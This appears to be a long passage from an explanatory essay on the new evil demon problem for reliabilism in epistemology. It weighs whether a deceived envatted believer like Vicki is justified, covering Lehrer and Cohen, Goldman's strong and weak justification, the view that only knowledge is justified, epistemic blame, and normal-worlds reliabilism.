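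The conclusion contradicts the claim that reliability is necessary for justification, but not the claim that it is sufficient, which was BonJour's target. A reliabilist could therefore say that reliability is one of several things that can justify a belief. But Norma shares whatever mental feature justifies Vicki's belief about the duck, so it's unclear what reliability contributes in Norma's case. John Pollock and Joseph Cruz, whom Graham quotes, conclude that reliability "has nothing to do with epistemic justification". The argument doesn't show this, because reliability may also justify a belief that the mental feature can justify alone. Still, Goldman claimed that reliability explains why beliefs are justified, and a reliabilist who takes this position has to say what reliability still explains.

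Howell (2014), in *Epistemic internalism and perceptual content*, sets out a version of the argument that replaces (2) with the general principle that if all my experiences are the same in two situations, my perceptual beliefs are equally justified in both. Howell points out that a reliabilist can reject this principle as begging the question, since reliabilism is the view that something besides experience matters to justification. This complaint has less force against (2), which is a verdict on one case. People can accept that verdict before they have any theory of justification, as they accept Gettier's verdict on Smith.

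Howell also gives externalists a subtler reply. When we say that everything seems the same to Norma and Vicki, we could mean that their experiences feel the same or that those experiences present the world as being the same. The computer copies how Norma's experiences feel, but how an experience presents the world is presumably what matters for a belief about a duck. Howell compares experiences to the printed word "dog", which stands for dogs by convention, not because of the shapes of its letters. If experiences likewise represent things only because of their usual causes, two experiences could feel alike but represent different things, and the argument would switch between the two meanings of "seems the same".

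Internalists can answer that how an experience feels alone determines how it presents the world. Howell argues that this answer implies that perception misrepresents the world even for people like Norma, which makes it hard for internalists to explain how perception justifies anything. Whether or not he is right, the reply doesn't answer every version of the case. If the computer took over only last night, after Vicki had lived for thirty years among real ducks, her experiences would have acquired their content in the ordinary way.

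### Lehrer and Cohen

Graham credits the problem to Stewart Cohen, who discovered it as a graduate student at the University of Arizona. Lehrer and Cohen first published it in *Justification, Truth, and Coherence* (1983), which is about the connection between justification and truth. Knowledge is more than being right by luck, so justification must have something to do with truth, but it can't guarantee truth, because then we would know hardly any of what we think we know. Lehrer and Cohen thought that even reliabilism's looser connection was too strong.

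In their original story, a powerful demon or a malevolent scientist has made our own perception, memory and inference unreliable without our knowing. Our experiences and reasoning would be the same as they would have been otherwise, so they say we would be just as well justified. They call justification a "normative concept", meaning that it evaluates how well someone has pursued the goals of believing truths and avoiding errors. If we have reason to believe that perception is reliable, an improbable accident that makes it unreliable doesn't take our justification away.

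Graham's internalist thinks it is enough that Vicki has no reason to distrust her experience, but Lehrer and Cohen give her a positive reason to trust it, and they build their own theory around that reason. On their theory, each of us has an "acceptance system", the set of things we accept in order to get at the truth and avoid error. A belief is justified only if it is more probable, relative to that system, than anything that competes with it, including the hypothesis that one's senses are unreliable at the moment. Vicki accepts that her eyes are generally reliable and that computers hardly ever deceive people in vats. Relative to what she accepts, it is very probable that there is a duck, so her belief is justified. A justified belief can therefore be unreliable, as long as its reliability is probable relative to what the believer accepts.

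Lehrer and Cohen then concede that there is "some reason for saying" that deceived people are not as well justified as they think they are. Later discussions of the problem tend to leave this out. To accommodate the point, they use Lehrer's distinction between personal and verific justification. A belief is personally justified if it coheres with the believer's acceptance system as it stands, and verifically justified if it would still cohere after we deleted every error from the system. Norma's belief about the duck passes both tests. Deleting Vicki's errors removes her assumption that her eyes are reliable, and with it the support for her belief. So Lehrer and Cohen already recognised, when they introduced the problem, a kind of justification that Norma has and Vicki lacks. They use the word "justification" on its own only for the personal kind, and (2) is true only of that kind.

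Lehrer and Cohen's theory is demanding. They say that someone who sees a duck but can't assess how reliable his eyes are has information about the duck but not knowledge. They didn't expect everyone to agree, and Goldman surely wouldn't, since he thought that small children and animals can have justified beliefs. But one can accept their verdict on the deceived without accepting their theory.

Cohen (1984) developed the objection further in *Justification and truth*. Howell quotes him as saying that if a demon were deceiving us, "we would have every reason for holding our beliefs" that we have now. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cohen added that someone whose belief fits the available evidence is not responsible for "circumstances beyond his ken".

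Part of the objection's appeal may come from fallibilism, the widely accepted view that false beliefs can be justified. Grundmann, in *New Lessons from Old Demons*, suggests that the verdict on the deceived looks like a natural extension of this view. Maria's belief about the milk was false and justified, so it can seem that all of Vicki's beliefs could be too. But this doesn't follow automatically from fallibilism, so the verdict on Vicki needs separate support. Reliabilists already allow that any one of Norma's 1,000 beliefs could be false and still justified, but they deny that all 1,000 could be, just as someone can say that any ticket in a raffle might lose without saying that they all might.

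### Norms, duties and good sense

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three ways of supporting the claim that the deceived are justified. Cohen argued that anyone who denies it has forgotten that justification is a normative notion. To call a belief justified is to assess it favourably, and it seems unfair to judge Vicki's beliefs unfavourably because of a computer she can't detect. But many normative assessments depend on facts that people can't be expected to know. If a traveller takes a stranger's suitcase because it looks exactly like hers, we excuse her, but she still had no right to take it. So a reliabilist can agree with Cohen that justification is normative and still say that it depends partly on facts the believer isn't aware of.

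*Reliability and Two Kinds of Epistemic Justification* takes this reply further. It distinguishes the objective justification that interests externalists from the subjective justification that interests internalists, and argues that Cohen's example concerns only the subjective kind and so is no counterexample to externalism. If that is right, the two sides have been discussing different things. But this defence is awkward for Goldman, because he wanted to describe the standards people already use. If they ordinarily call beliefs like Vicki's justified, he can't dismiss their verdict by saying he meant another kind of justification.

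Other philosophers support the verdict by appealing to duty. On their view, a belief is justified if one can hold it without violating any epistemic duty, and Vicki has considered her evidence and believed what it suggests. If we have a duty not to hold unjustified beliefs and reliabilism is true, Vicki has broken that duty 1,000 times on a single walk, and it seems harsh to blame her. This argument assumes that people who fail in a duty deserve blame. Alvin Plantinga states that assumption but restricts it to "subjective" duty. People can fail in an objective duty without being at fault, as the traveller did, so some reliabilists say that deceived people are blameless but not justified.

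It is also odd to apply duties to perception. Lehrer and Cohen draw on the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, who thought that when we see a familiar object right in front of us, we often can't reason ourselves out of believing in it. They think we choose at a later stage, when we accept or reject the information from our senses. If Vicki can't help believing that there is a duck, the fact that she broke no duty counts for little in the belief's favor.

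The appeal to rationality is more persuasive. Harold Langsam holds that a justified belief is one held in a rational way, and few people would call Vicki irrational. Howell imagines an internalist making the point with a deceived woman who has exactly the experiences of someone holding a cold glass of beer. Surely she should believe that she is holding a beer, and would be mad to believe that she is holding a chainsaw. If she should believe that she is holding a beer, it is hard to see how that belief could fail to be justified.

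A reliabilist who calls Vicki irrational has to find the mistake in her reasoning, and Norma reasons in the same way. Graham reports that reliabilists who deny that Vicki is justified usually don't try. They grant that she is rational and suspect that internalists treat "rational" and "justified" as synonyms. The internalist's last step is also open to question, because it may be that Vicki should prefer "beer" to "chainsaw" only as the better of the two, which doesn't make it good enough to be justified. She could suspend judgement instead. But nothing in her experience gives her a reason to do that, and if she should do it anyway, it is hard to see why Norma shouldn't.

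Each of these arguments equates justification with something Vicki has, such as a clear conscience or good sense. A reliabilist who doesn't share the verdict on Vicki can reject this equation, so the arguments alone are unlikely to change anyone's mind.

### A heron and a crane

The chainsaw raises a different difficulty, which remains even if nobody in a vat has justified beliefs. Carl is in a vat next to Vicki's, and the computer gives them both the experience of a tall grey bird at the edge of a pond. Vicki studies its beak and legs for a minute and concludes that it is a heron. Carl, who has always wanted to see a crane, glances at it and concludes that it is a crane. There is no bird, so both beliefs are false, and so are all the other beliefs they form in these ways.

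Vicki's belief seems much better than Carl's, but simple reliabilism implies that his is no less justified. Justification is supposed to rise and fall with reliability, and careful looking and hopeful glancing each have a truth ratio of 0 in the vat world. Goldman's example of the mountain goat now counts against his view, because in that world a good look is no more accurate than a glimpse, yet it still seems the better basis for a belief. This suggests that our sense of the difference between them doesn't depend on how often they succeed in the world where they are used.

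Beddor describes a partial answer from Lyons, who denies that the deceived are justified. Some of Vicki's beliefs come from conditionally reliable processes. If she infers from her beliefs about a heron and a duck that there are at least two birds on the pond, her inference is as good as Norma's. Lyons regards this as a merit, although it falls short of justification. If Carl infers from his belief about a crane that he will win the lottery, his conclusion lacks even that merit, so Lyons can rank Vicki's conclusion above Carl's.

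Lyons can't rank the heron belief against the crane belief in the same way, because neither Vicki nor Carl inferred those beliefs from others. He accepts this, but Beddor finds it unsatisfying, since the beliefs that made the case striking were perceptual. Beddor also doubts that conditional reliability is worth much by itself. For example, Ken believes that the moon is made of cheese and that techno is the highest form of art, and he infers that both are true. The inference is valid, but the conclusion is as absurd as the beliefs it came from.

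### Necessity and luck

Graham traces the conflict to two facts that hardly anyone disputes. Beliefs that take perceptual experience at face value are justified unless something defeats them, and taking experience at face value is a reliable way of reaching the truth. Reliabilists think the second fact helps explain the first. Internalists reply that it can't, because the first fact holds in every possible world, while the second holds only in worlds like Norma's.

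We can set the disagreement out more exactly. Let E mean that a belief comes from taking experience at face value, with nothing to defeat it. Let J mean that the belief is justified, and R that the process behind it is reliable in the believer's world. Then these three claims can't all be true:

- (a) In every possible world, if E, then J.
- (b) In every possible world, if J, then R.
- (c) In some possible world, E but not R.

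Together, (a) and (b) imply that in every possible world, if E, then R, which contradicts (c). Any two of the claims are consistent, so we only have to give up one.

Few philosophers would give up (c), since Vicki's world seems possible, as does a much less exotic world full of mirages. Internalists give up (b). Some reliabilists give up (a) and accept that Vicki's beliefs are unjustified. Graham, borrowing a word from Ernest Sosa, calls this the "heroic" response. Others, including Goldman at various times, keep (a) and change what R means, so that a process has to be reliable in some special set of circumstances, which need not be the believer's own.

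If the usual verdict on Vicki is correct, her case refutes (b), because a single justified belief from an unreliable process is a counterexample. The case doesn't establish (a), which is about every possible perceiver, or mentalism, the view that Feldman and Conee prefer. Norma and Vicki have the same mental states, but they also form beliefs by the same process, and that process is reliable in Norma's world. An externalist could say that this is why both are justified. Grundmann notes that many philosophers take the case to favour mentalism, but argues that something very close to the usual verdict is compatible with a reliability requirement.

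Giving up (b) also has a drawback. According to Beddor, reliabilism explains why we want justified beliefs as well as true ones, because on that view having justified beliefs is a good way of getting true ones. Evidentialists can reply that a justified belief is likely to be true given the believer's evidence. But if Vicki's evidence consists only of her experiences, she can meet that standard 1,000 times and be wrong every time. Reliabilists doubt that such a loose connection with truth is worth caring about. Lehrer and Cohen's theory requires more, since Vicki's belief must be probably reliable given everything she accepts, but the computer has made sure that what she accepts about her eyes is false.

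### Who shares the verdict?

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most epistemologists who have discussed the case think the deceived are as justified as we are. It lists Kent Bach, Bill Brewer and Jonathan Sutton among those who disagree. Graham adds Thomas Senor, Lyons and Sanford Goldberg, though Goldberg has told him that he has changed his mind. The claim about most epistemologists is an impression of the published literature, not a survey result, and philosophers who find an example compelling are more likely to write about it.

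Some philosophers also have an intuition that counts against the counterexample. Grundmann observes that many of them think you can't get justified beliefs from your senses unless you are justified in believing that you aren't dreaming. He thinks the best explanation is that experience in dreams is unreliable, and that an unreliable source can't give anyone new justification. The explanation can't be that dreams are always false, because a man asleep in his bed may dream that he is in bed. If he is right, some of the people who call Vicki justified rely on a reliability requirement when they think about dreams. An internalist could answer that dreams don't feel like waking life, so a dreamer, unlike Vicki, isn't Norma's mental duplicate.

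Goldman was describing an ordinary notion, so what people outside philosophy think matters too. To find out, *A Naturalistic Approach to the Generality Problem* (Olsson 2016) proposes showing two groups of people about twenty short films in which someone forms a belief. One group would say whether each belief is justified, and the other would say whether the person reached it in a reliable way. Using separate groups prevents the answer to one question from influencing the answer to the other. If the two sets of answers match, that would support reliabilism as an account of the ordinary notion. If nearly everyone in the first group calls a belief justified and nearly everyone in the second says it was reached unreliably, that would count clearly against reliabilism as such an account.

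In Martin Jönsson's experiments, ratings of reliability correlated with ratings of justification. *A Reliabilism Built on Cognitive Convergence* (2013) reports that judgements of reliability were also "very strongly correlated" with judgements about knowledge. Olsson adds that for some clips every participant described the process in the same way, and that Jönsson took care to keep the order of the examples from affecting the results.

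These findings suggest that people closely link reliability and justification. They don't show how people would judge a case where someone has one of reliability and good evidence but not the other, because Jönsson used everyday scenarios, in which a person with a reliable method generally has good evidence too. An evidentialist would have predicted much the same correlation. The philosopher John Turri interprets the experiments differently and calls his own findings "the final exhibit in a conclusive case" for abandoning reliabilism. But his evidence is about when people attribute knowledge, and everyone already agrees that Vicki doesn't know there is a duck.

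Putting Vicki's story to Olsson's two groups would be a more direct test. If the first group called her belief justified and the second called her way of forming it unreliable, simple reliabilism would fail as an account of the ordinary notion of justification. But the second group might well call it reliable, reasoning that looking in good light is a reliable way to tell that a duck is there, in which case they would be judging Vicki's eyesight by how eyesight works outside the vat.

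## The brainwashed believer: are the deceived justified or only blameless?

Reliabilists who accept that Vicki's belief about the duck is unjustified have to explain why so many people think otherwise. They usually say that people notice something good about Vicki and mistake it for justification.

Wilson Mulnix (2013), in *Reliabilism and Demon World Victims*, separates two thoughts behind the usual verdict. The parity thought is that we must say the same about the justification of Vicki's beliefs as we say about Norma's. The responsibility thought is that Vicki forms her beliefs responsibly, so they should count as justified even if her faculties are unreliable. A person can hold either thought without the other. Richard Fumerton, an internalist, accepts parity but thinks that justification has nothing to do with praise or blame. He also points out that parity alone doesn't show that Vicki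 is justified, since a sceptic could accept it and conclude that neither woman is. A reliabilist who wants to explain the verdict away has to deal with both thoughts.

### Only seeming to have the right

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some who reject the verdict say that people whose beliefs come from hallucinations only appear to have a right to them. Graham explains that, on this view, justification is supposed to be a good route to truth and knowledge, and Vicki's beliefs about her surroundings have no chance of being true. Two hikers can read the same map equally well, but it is a good guide only for the one who is in the country it depicts.

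*Why There is No Justified Belief at Demon Worlds* (2011) defends the denial by treating "justification" as a technical term, since it argues that the ordinary concept is splintered and may not be a single concept at all. In this technical sense, justification is whatever plays the main part in turning true belief into knowledge. Whatever plays that part must be closely tied to truth, so nobody in a demon's world has justified beliefs about their surroundings.

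The essay's claim that Gettier introduced the term for this purpose is doubtful, because he was attacking a definition he attributed to others. But the argument still gives reliabilists a reason to care about a property that Vicki lacks, whatever they call it.

Lyons (2012), in *Should Reliabilists Be Worried About Demon Worlds?*, thinks that when we reflect on the case, the perceptual beliefs of deceived people don't seem justified after all. He adds that this is a problem for internalists, who ought to be able to agree but can't easily do so, because anything they say against the beliefs of Vicki, who is deceived, will also apply to those of Norma, her undeceived counterpart. His argument works only if readers share his reaction, though, and most philosophers who have written about the case don't.

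Vicki reasons without error and is exactly as rational as Norma. If people mistake her rationality for justification, that would explain both the responsibility thought and the parity thought. Jarrett Leplin similarly distinguishes a justified believer from a justified belief.

How much this explains depends on what "rational" means. If it means only that a person's beliefs fit together, then Carl, who glanced at the tall grey bird and called it a crane because he hoped it was one, may be as rational as Vicki, who studied it and called it a heron. To rank Vicki above him, the reliabilist has to say that being rational also involves letting experience guide one's beliefs. Many internalists will reply that this is what they mean by "justified".

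### If only knowledge is justified

Some externalists who aren't reliabilists also deny that Vicki is justified. Jonathan Sutton and Timothy Williamson hold that a belief is justified only if it amounts to knowledge, a view Heil calls J=K in *Finding Excuses for J=K*. Vicki doesn't know that there is a duck in front of her, so on this view her belief is unjustified. But Maria's belief about the milk is unjustified too, because it was false. A process reliabilist can call Maria justified and Vicki unjustified, since Maria's memory is reliable, while defenders of J=K have to say that both women merely have a good excuse. Littlejohn's *A justification for excuses* answers Jessica Brown's criticisms of J=K.

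Kelly (2025), in *The New Evil Demon Problem and the Nature of Evidence*, gives an example that makes this hard to accept. You watch a fair coin land heads fifty times in a row. The chance of that is about one in a quadrillion, so you conclude, falsely, that the coin is biased. A defender of J=K could say that you should believe only that the coin is probably biased. Kelly replies that we can still ask what you should think about the plain claim that it is biased, and that it would be absurd to keep suspending judgement after a million heads.

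Williamson explains excuses with three norms. The primary norm is to believe only what you know. It gives rise to a secondary norm, to be the kind of person who tends to obey the primary one, and a tertiary norm, to do what such a person would do in your situation. Vicki breaks the primary norm when she believes that there is a duck. But someone who tends to believe only what they know would have believed the same thing given her experiences, so she obeys the tertiary norm and has an excuse.

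Williamson argues that obeying the tertiary norm isn't enough for justification, and he relies on examples of people who seem to obey it but whose beliefs are clearly unjustified. Dykstra, in *What is the tertiary norm of belief?*, argues that these people obey the norm only as Williamson roughly states it, and that they break it when it is stated more carefully. If Dykstra is right, Williamson needs another reason for saying that Vicki is merely excused.

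### A flat-earther and a clairvoyant

Many externalists compare Vicki to the traveller who took the wrong suitcase and has an excuse, but not a justification, for doing so. By contrast, someone who smashes a stranger's car window to save a baby from the heat is justified, because breaking the window was the right thing to do.

As Ballarini argues in *Epistemic Blame and the New Evil Demon Problem*, it is hard to find a kind of blame that makes this comparison work. It has to apply to people whose beliefs are clearly bad, but not to Vicki. Ballarini's examples of such people include a man who believes that the Earth is flat and explains away all the evidence against it, and Maud, who trusts her clairvoyance despite excellent evidence that clairvoyance is impossible. The criticism of them is meant to be epistemic, so we should suppose that their beliefs harm nobody.

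Moral blame often involves anger or resentment. It would be wrong to resent Vicki for believing in the duck, but it also seems wrong to resent the flat-earther if his stubbornness is harmless. A milder kind of blame might be to trust people less and be less willing to investigate things with them. That is a sensible response to the flat-earther, but also to Vicki, since hardly anyone could be a worse source of information about what is in front of her.

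An externalist can answer that distrusting Vicki is only a precaution, because her errors come from bad luck and not from a bad intellectual character. Ballarini asks what makes a character bad. Vicki's is terrible if the test is whether it tends to produce false beliefs in her own world, but fine if the test is whether it tends to do so in a world like ours. But an externalist who can judge her character by a world like ours could judge the justification of her beliefs the same way, and would then have no need to excuse her.

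Ballarini considers two other accounts of blame. On the first, people are to blame only if they have wronged somebody. Vicki hasn't wronged anyone by believing there is a duck, but neither have the flat-earther and Maud. On the second, people are to blame if they aren't responsive enough to the reasons they have. An externalist can't say that Vicki responds correctly to her reasons in this case, because that would make her belief justified. The externalist has to say that Vicki is generally good at responding to reasons, and so has to decide again whether to judge her by her own world or another.

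Ballarini allows that Vicki may have some other merit, short of justification, that the dogmatists lack, perhaps good intellectual dispositions. So the argument leaves room for denying that Vicki is justified, but it removes much of the support that everyday morality seemed to give that denial. *Scepticism about epistemic blame* (2023) goes further and argues that there is probably no distinctively epistemic kind of blame, because ordinary evaluation of people's beliefs already does everything that such blame is supposed to do. If so, calling Vicki epistemically blameless does not credit her with anything, since the flat-earther is epistemically blameless too.

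### Goldman's two kinds of justification

In *Strong and Weak Justification* (1988), Goldman tried to accommodate both sides. He imagined a man in a prescientific culture who predicts the future by astrology. Everyone around him respects the method, and nobody has any idea of statistics or experiments. When a prediction fails, the astrologers explain it away, and he isn't in a position to see through their explanations. We are inclined to call his predictions unjustified because the method is bad, but also justified because he couldn't be expected to know that. Goldman concluded that there are two kinds of justification.

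A belief is strongly justified if it comes from a sufficiently reliable process and nothing in the believer's state of mind undermines it. If the believer also uses a learned method, such as astrology or statistics, the method has to be reliable too, and the believer must have acquired it in a suitable way. A belief is weakly justified if it is badly formed but the believer isn't to blame. Goldman proposed that four conditions are enough for this:

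1. The process or method that produced the belief is unreliable.
2. The believer doesn't think that it is unreliable.
3. The believer has no reliable way of telling that it is.
4. No process that the believer thinks is reliable would, if used, lead the believer to think that it is unreliable.

Both Vicki and the man who trusts astrology meet all four conditions. Someone might object that Vicki has a reliable way of finding out about her eyes. She could take her present beliefs as premises and conclude, "My perceptual processes are unreliable." This method would produce only that belief, which would be true. Goldman doubted that a procedure with a single result counts as a method, and he thought this one wasn't available to Vicki in any useful sense, because everything she believes and experiences leads her away from it.

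One might also object that this makes strong justification a matter of luck, since Norma has it only because nobody put her in a vat. Goldman accepted that. Luck also affects how accountable we hold people. If two truck drivers are equally reckless but only one hits a child, we hold that driver more accountable. Goldman thought weak justification could satisfy our wish for a kind of justification that doesn't depend on luck in this way.

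Laurence BonJour objected that Goldman's distinction misses the point. He took the usual verdict to be that deceived people are "at least as justified in their beliefs as we are in ours". On Goldman's account, Norma's belief is strongly justified and Vicki's only weakly, so the two women have different kinds of justification. Goldman had explained why we think deceived people are blameless, but not why we think they are as justified as we are.

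The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a simple repair: drop the requirement that a weakly justified belief be unreliably formed. Any blameless belief would then be weakly justified. This would change Goldman's view very little, because he already thought that people with well-formed beliefs are blameless. Norma's belief would be justified in both senses and Vicki's only in the weak sense, so the two women would be equals in that sense.

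Weak justification also covers too many other people. Suppose that technicians have brainwashed Walter into being sure that there is a duck in the bandstand. He hasn't seen or heard a duck, he doesn't remember anyone mentioning one, and the technicians have made certain that he never wonders why he believes it. Walter isn't to blame for his belief, so on the repaired account it is weakly justified, like Vicki's. But as the philosopher Robert Audi stresses, deceived people's beliefs seem to have more in their favor than brainwashed people's do. Strong justification doesn't explain the difference, because neither Vicki nor Walter has it.

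Goldman could reply that Walter is to blame if he could have noticed that he had no grounds for his belief. But the technicians may have taken that ability away. A better reply uses the distinction between excuses and exemptions, which Ballarini also discusses. We exempt infants and temporarily insane people from blame because they lack the relevant abilities, whereas people with an excuse have them. Littlejohn, whom Ballarini quotes, says that an excuse requires "excellence in the exercise of her rational capacities", a standard that Vicki meets and Walter doesn't.

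This puts Vicki above Walter, as Audi wanted. Both are blameless, but she ranks above him because she responded well to what she had to go on, and an internalist will say that this makes her belief justified.

### What Vicki has to go on

The obvious difference between Vicki and Walter is that Vicki has evidence of a duck and Walter has none. Williamson's theory of evidence makes this difficult to say, because it equates a person's evidence with what the person knows. Norma's evidence includes the fact that there is a duck on the pond and many other facts about the park. Vicki knows none of these facts, so she has far less evidence than Norma, and it's unclear whether she has any evidence for the duck.

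Kelly thinks Williamson's theory is the best available because it fits how people talk about evidence outside philosophy. A prosecutor cites the fact that the defendant's DNA was on the weapon, and climate scientists cite the fact that glaciers are retreating. Several people can know the same fact and so share the same evidence, which they couldn't do if evidence consisted of private experiences.

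In 2000, Williamson answered cases like Vicki's by saying that she still knows that there appears to be a duck, and that this is evidence that there is one. But people may rarely form beliefs about how things appear. Kelly imagines two deceived people whose beliefs about the world follow their experiences equally closely, but only one of them also forms beliefs about appearances. On Williamson's answer, only that person has evidence for her beliefs about the world, although the two seem equally rational. Kelly grants that this isn't decisive, because Williamson could say that both of them know how things appear, even if only one has beliefs about it.

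Williamson took a different position in 2023. He now thinks that deceived people's evidence doesn't support their beliefs, and that we judge these people favourably because they have good dispositions operating in bad circumstances. Kelly considers this a step in the wrong direction and compares the demon to a murderer who frames a butler. The murderer puts the butler's fingerprints on the weapon and leaves searches about disposing of bodies on the butler's computer. He is relying on the detectives to respond rationally to evidence. If they were bigots, he might do better to draw attention to the butler's race. Kelly argues that the demon does the same on every subject at once, so the demon's victims, like the detectives, have strong but misleading evidence, and their beliefs are rational.

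The comparison is less helpful than it looks, because the detectives have two advantages that Vicki lacks. They know that the butler's fingerprints are on the weapon, so Williamson can say that they have evidence. Fingerprints also usually point to the right person, so a reliabilist can say that their reasoning is reliable. The comparison does show that a deceiver can exploit people's rationality, but most of the reliabilists who deny that Vicki is justified already agree that she is rational.

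Kelly's other argument is that when you believe you have a headache, it seems natural to say that the pain itself justifies your belief. But a pain isn't a fact that you know, so if whatever justifies a belief is evidence for it, some evidence isn't knowledge. Kelly infers that visual experiences can be evidence too, and so that Vicki has evidence for the duck whether or not she ever thinks about how things appear to her.

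A reliabilist could accept the first part of this argument and resist the second. Your belief about the headache is about the pain, so it is true whenever you have the pain. Vicki's belief is about a duck, and she can have the experience when there is no duck.

On Kelly's view, Norma's evidence includes her experiences and the facts she knows, while Vicki's includes only the experiences and the little she knows, which is still enough to justify her belief. Kelly argues that Norma's extra evidence still matters because it can affect what she is able to know. Scientists whose evidence includes the retreat of the glaciers may know that the planet is warming. If they had only their experiences to go on, they might not know it, even if it were true and they were justified in believing it. People also often have more evidence than they need for a justified belief. You could lose some of your evidence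 about your family and still be justified in most of what you believe about them.

Kelly can therefore say that Vicki is justified, that she is better placed than Walter, and that Norma has something Vicki lacks. But he gives up the claim that justification requires reliability, and his view doesn't explain why the experience of a duck should be evidence of a duck at all. A reliabilist can explain this in Norma's case, because ducks usually cause such experiences in her world. They never do in Vicki's world, so the same explanation can cover her belief only by appealing to a world other than her own.

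## Wishes that come true and working clairvoyance: measuring reliability in another world

In 1979, four years before Lehrer and Cohen published their objection, Goldman had already considered measuring reliability in a world other than the believer's. He imagined a possible world in which a benevolent demon arranges things so that beliefs formed by wishful thinking usually come true. Suppose that Otto lives there and badly wants a letter from his sister. He believes that one will come today only because he wants it to, and the demon makes sure that it does. Wishful thinking is reliable in Otto's world, so simple reliabilism implies that his belief is justified. Goldman's first reaction was that it surely isn't, but he added that neither his own intuitions nor those of the people he had asked were entirely clear.

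For the puzzle to arise, Otto must believe in the letter purely because he wants it, and he must not have noticed that his wishes tend to come true. Goldman thought that if people in Otto's world learned this from experience and drew conclusions from it, their beliefs would plainly be justified, because they would rest on ordinary induction.

Otto's case challenges the claim that reliability is sufficient for justification, and Vicki's challenges the claim that it is necessary. Changing the domain of evaluation might solve both problems. Goldman suggested several ways of dealing with Otto, and each has consequences for Vicki.

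### Four ways of dealing with Otto

Goldman could accept that Otto's belief is justified, since wishful thinking is reliable where Otto lives. But this leaves the theory unchanged, so it still implies that none of Vicki's beliefs about her surroundings are justified.

Another option was to measure reliability only in environments that nobody has purposely arranged to agree or conflict with people's beliefs. Otto's successes then don't count, because the demon arranged them, and wishful thinking does badly elsewhere. Vicki's failures don't count either, because the computer arranged them, and careful looking mostly leads to the truth where nobody interferes. This gives the verdicts many people want, that wishful thinking doesn't justify Otto's beliefs and that Vicki's belief about the duck is justified.

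Graham objects that a benevolent God may have designed the universe and may keep it running. Human perception would then be reliable because of manipulation, but we wouldn't conclude that nobody knows anything. Descartes thought a benevolent creator would be a reason to trust our faculties. Graham adds that people change their surroundings all the time, and asks whether turning on the lights at night removes all justification for what we then see.

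The lights are the weaker example. Goldman excluded worlds that someone has arranged to fit or thwart people's beliefs, and a woman who switches on a lamp makes her furniture easier to see without moving it to match what she already thinks. The creator is harder to set aside. If God made the world and our minds to agree with each other, every environment in our world is manipulated, and Goldman's rule excludes them all when we measure reliability.

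The rule also excludes too little. Suppose a planet's atmosphere naturally produces so many mirages that its inhabitants are nearly always wrong about what lies ahead of them. Their careful beliefs seem as well justified as Vicki's, but nobody has manipulated their environment, so a ban on manipulation gives no reason to ignore their mistakes.

Goldman also suggested actual-world reliabilism, on which a belief in any possible world is justified if and only if it comes from a process that is reliable in our world. He thought we might make these judgements by noticing which processes seem to work around us and then applying the results to imaginary people. On this view, Otto's belief is unjustified because wishful thinking is unreliable in our world, while Vicki's is justified because careful looking is reliable here. If Norma lives in our world and her walk is typical, Vicki's way of forming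 beliefs has the same truth ratio as Norma's, 0.95, whatever happens in the vat. Vicki's studied belief about the heron is also better justified than Carl's hopeful belief about the crane, because careful looking is more accurate in our world than wishful thinking.

The drawback is that everyone's justification now depends on what our world is like. Goldman credits Mark Kaplan with the worry that wishful thinking might turn out to be reliable here. Perhaps our world contains a benevolent demon who has been lazy until now and will shortly start making our wishes come true. Wishful thinking would then be reliable in the long run, and actual-world reliabilism would imply that people who believe what they want to believe are justified, even those who do so today, before the demon has acted.

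A malevolent demon who also waited before starting would do more damage. If he began next week to deceive everyone forever, sight would have a poor long-run record in the actual world, and nobody, including Norma and Vicki, would have justified beliefs about ducks. Goldman could measure propensities instead of long-run frequencies, but this helps only if he excludes circumstances that a demon has changed, and then the problems about manipulation return.

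Goldman's last suggestion was to give up the usual form of a philosophical definition. He wrote that what we really want is an explanation of why we count some beliefs as justified and others as unjustified, and that this explanation has to refer to our beliefs about reliability, which may be wrong. We count Otto's belief as unjustified because we believe wishful thinking is unreliable, and a lazy demon we have never heard of doesn't change that. We count Vicki's belief as justified because we believe sight is reliable.

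Goldman admitted that he wasn't sure how to state this as a set of conditions for justification. Even if he had been, explaining why we call Vicki's belief justified wouldn't settle whether it is justified. In the same way, we can explain why people used to call whales fish by describing what they believed about whales, even though they were wrong.

### Normal worlds

In his 1986 book *Epistemology and Cognition*, Goldman again stated conditions for justification, but these conditions referred to our own beliefs. He now assessed beliefs by systems of rules that permit only some mental processes. Alston, in *Goldman on Epistemic Justification*, quotes the central proposal that a system of rules is right in any world if "it has a sufficiently high truth ratio in normal worlds". Normal worlds are those that fit our general beliefs about the actual world, including the sorts of objects, events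 and changes that occur in it. The rules make no difference to Vicki's case, so we can use Graham's simpler version, on which an undefeated belief in any world is justified if and only if it comes from a process that is reliable in normal worlds.

Suppose that there are only three normal worlds, that careful looking has truth ratios of 0.93, 0.95 and 0.97 in them, and that we take the average, 0.95. Norma's and Vicki's beliefs both come from careful looking, so both pass a threshold of 0.9. Vicki's ratio of 0 in her own world doesn't count, because a world where a computer deceives everybody doesn't fit our general beliefs. If hopeful glancing averages 0.4, Carl's belief about the crane fails. So does Walter's belief, which technicians planted in him, since people who implant beliefs have no general tendency to implant true ones. Vicki therefore ranks above Walter, which she didn't on Goldman's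 later account of weak justification.

Otto's belief is unjustified too, and so is the belief about the President that Norman's clairvoyance gave him, because we don't think clairvoyance works. The theory also handles Kaplan's lazy demon. If such a demon exists, the actual world isn't a normal world, and its truth ratios don't count. The same holds if we are in vats. Our beliefs about our surroundings would nearly all be false but still justified, whereas actual-world reliabilism would count both our beliefs and Vicki's as unjustified.

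All these results depend on what we believe our world to be like, and most of the objections to the theory concern that dependence. People have many general beliefs, and it is unclear which of them count. Depending on the choice, the normal worlds may differ dramatically from one another, and a process could be reliable in some and useless in others. It is also unclear who "we" are. Graham asks whether the word covers all humans who ever lived or only contemporary English-speaking epistemologists, and whether the standard changes as people change their minds.

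John Pollock and Joseph Cruz objected that our general beliefs might themselves be unjustified. Suppose that fear and rumour convinced nearly everyone that dreams reveal what distant relatives are doing. In the worlds that fit this belief, trusting such dreams is reliable. The theory therefore implies that people who trust them are justified, even in worlds where dreams reveal nothing. A related objection, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Christopher Peacocke, is that the theory makes it trivial that our general beliefs are justified, when this ought to be a serious question. Those beliefs are true in all normal worlds by definition, so a process that produced only those beliefs would be perfectly reliable there.

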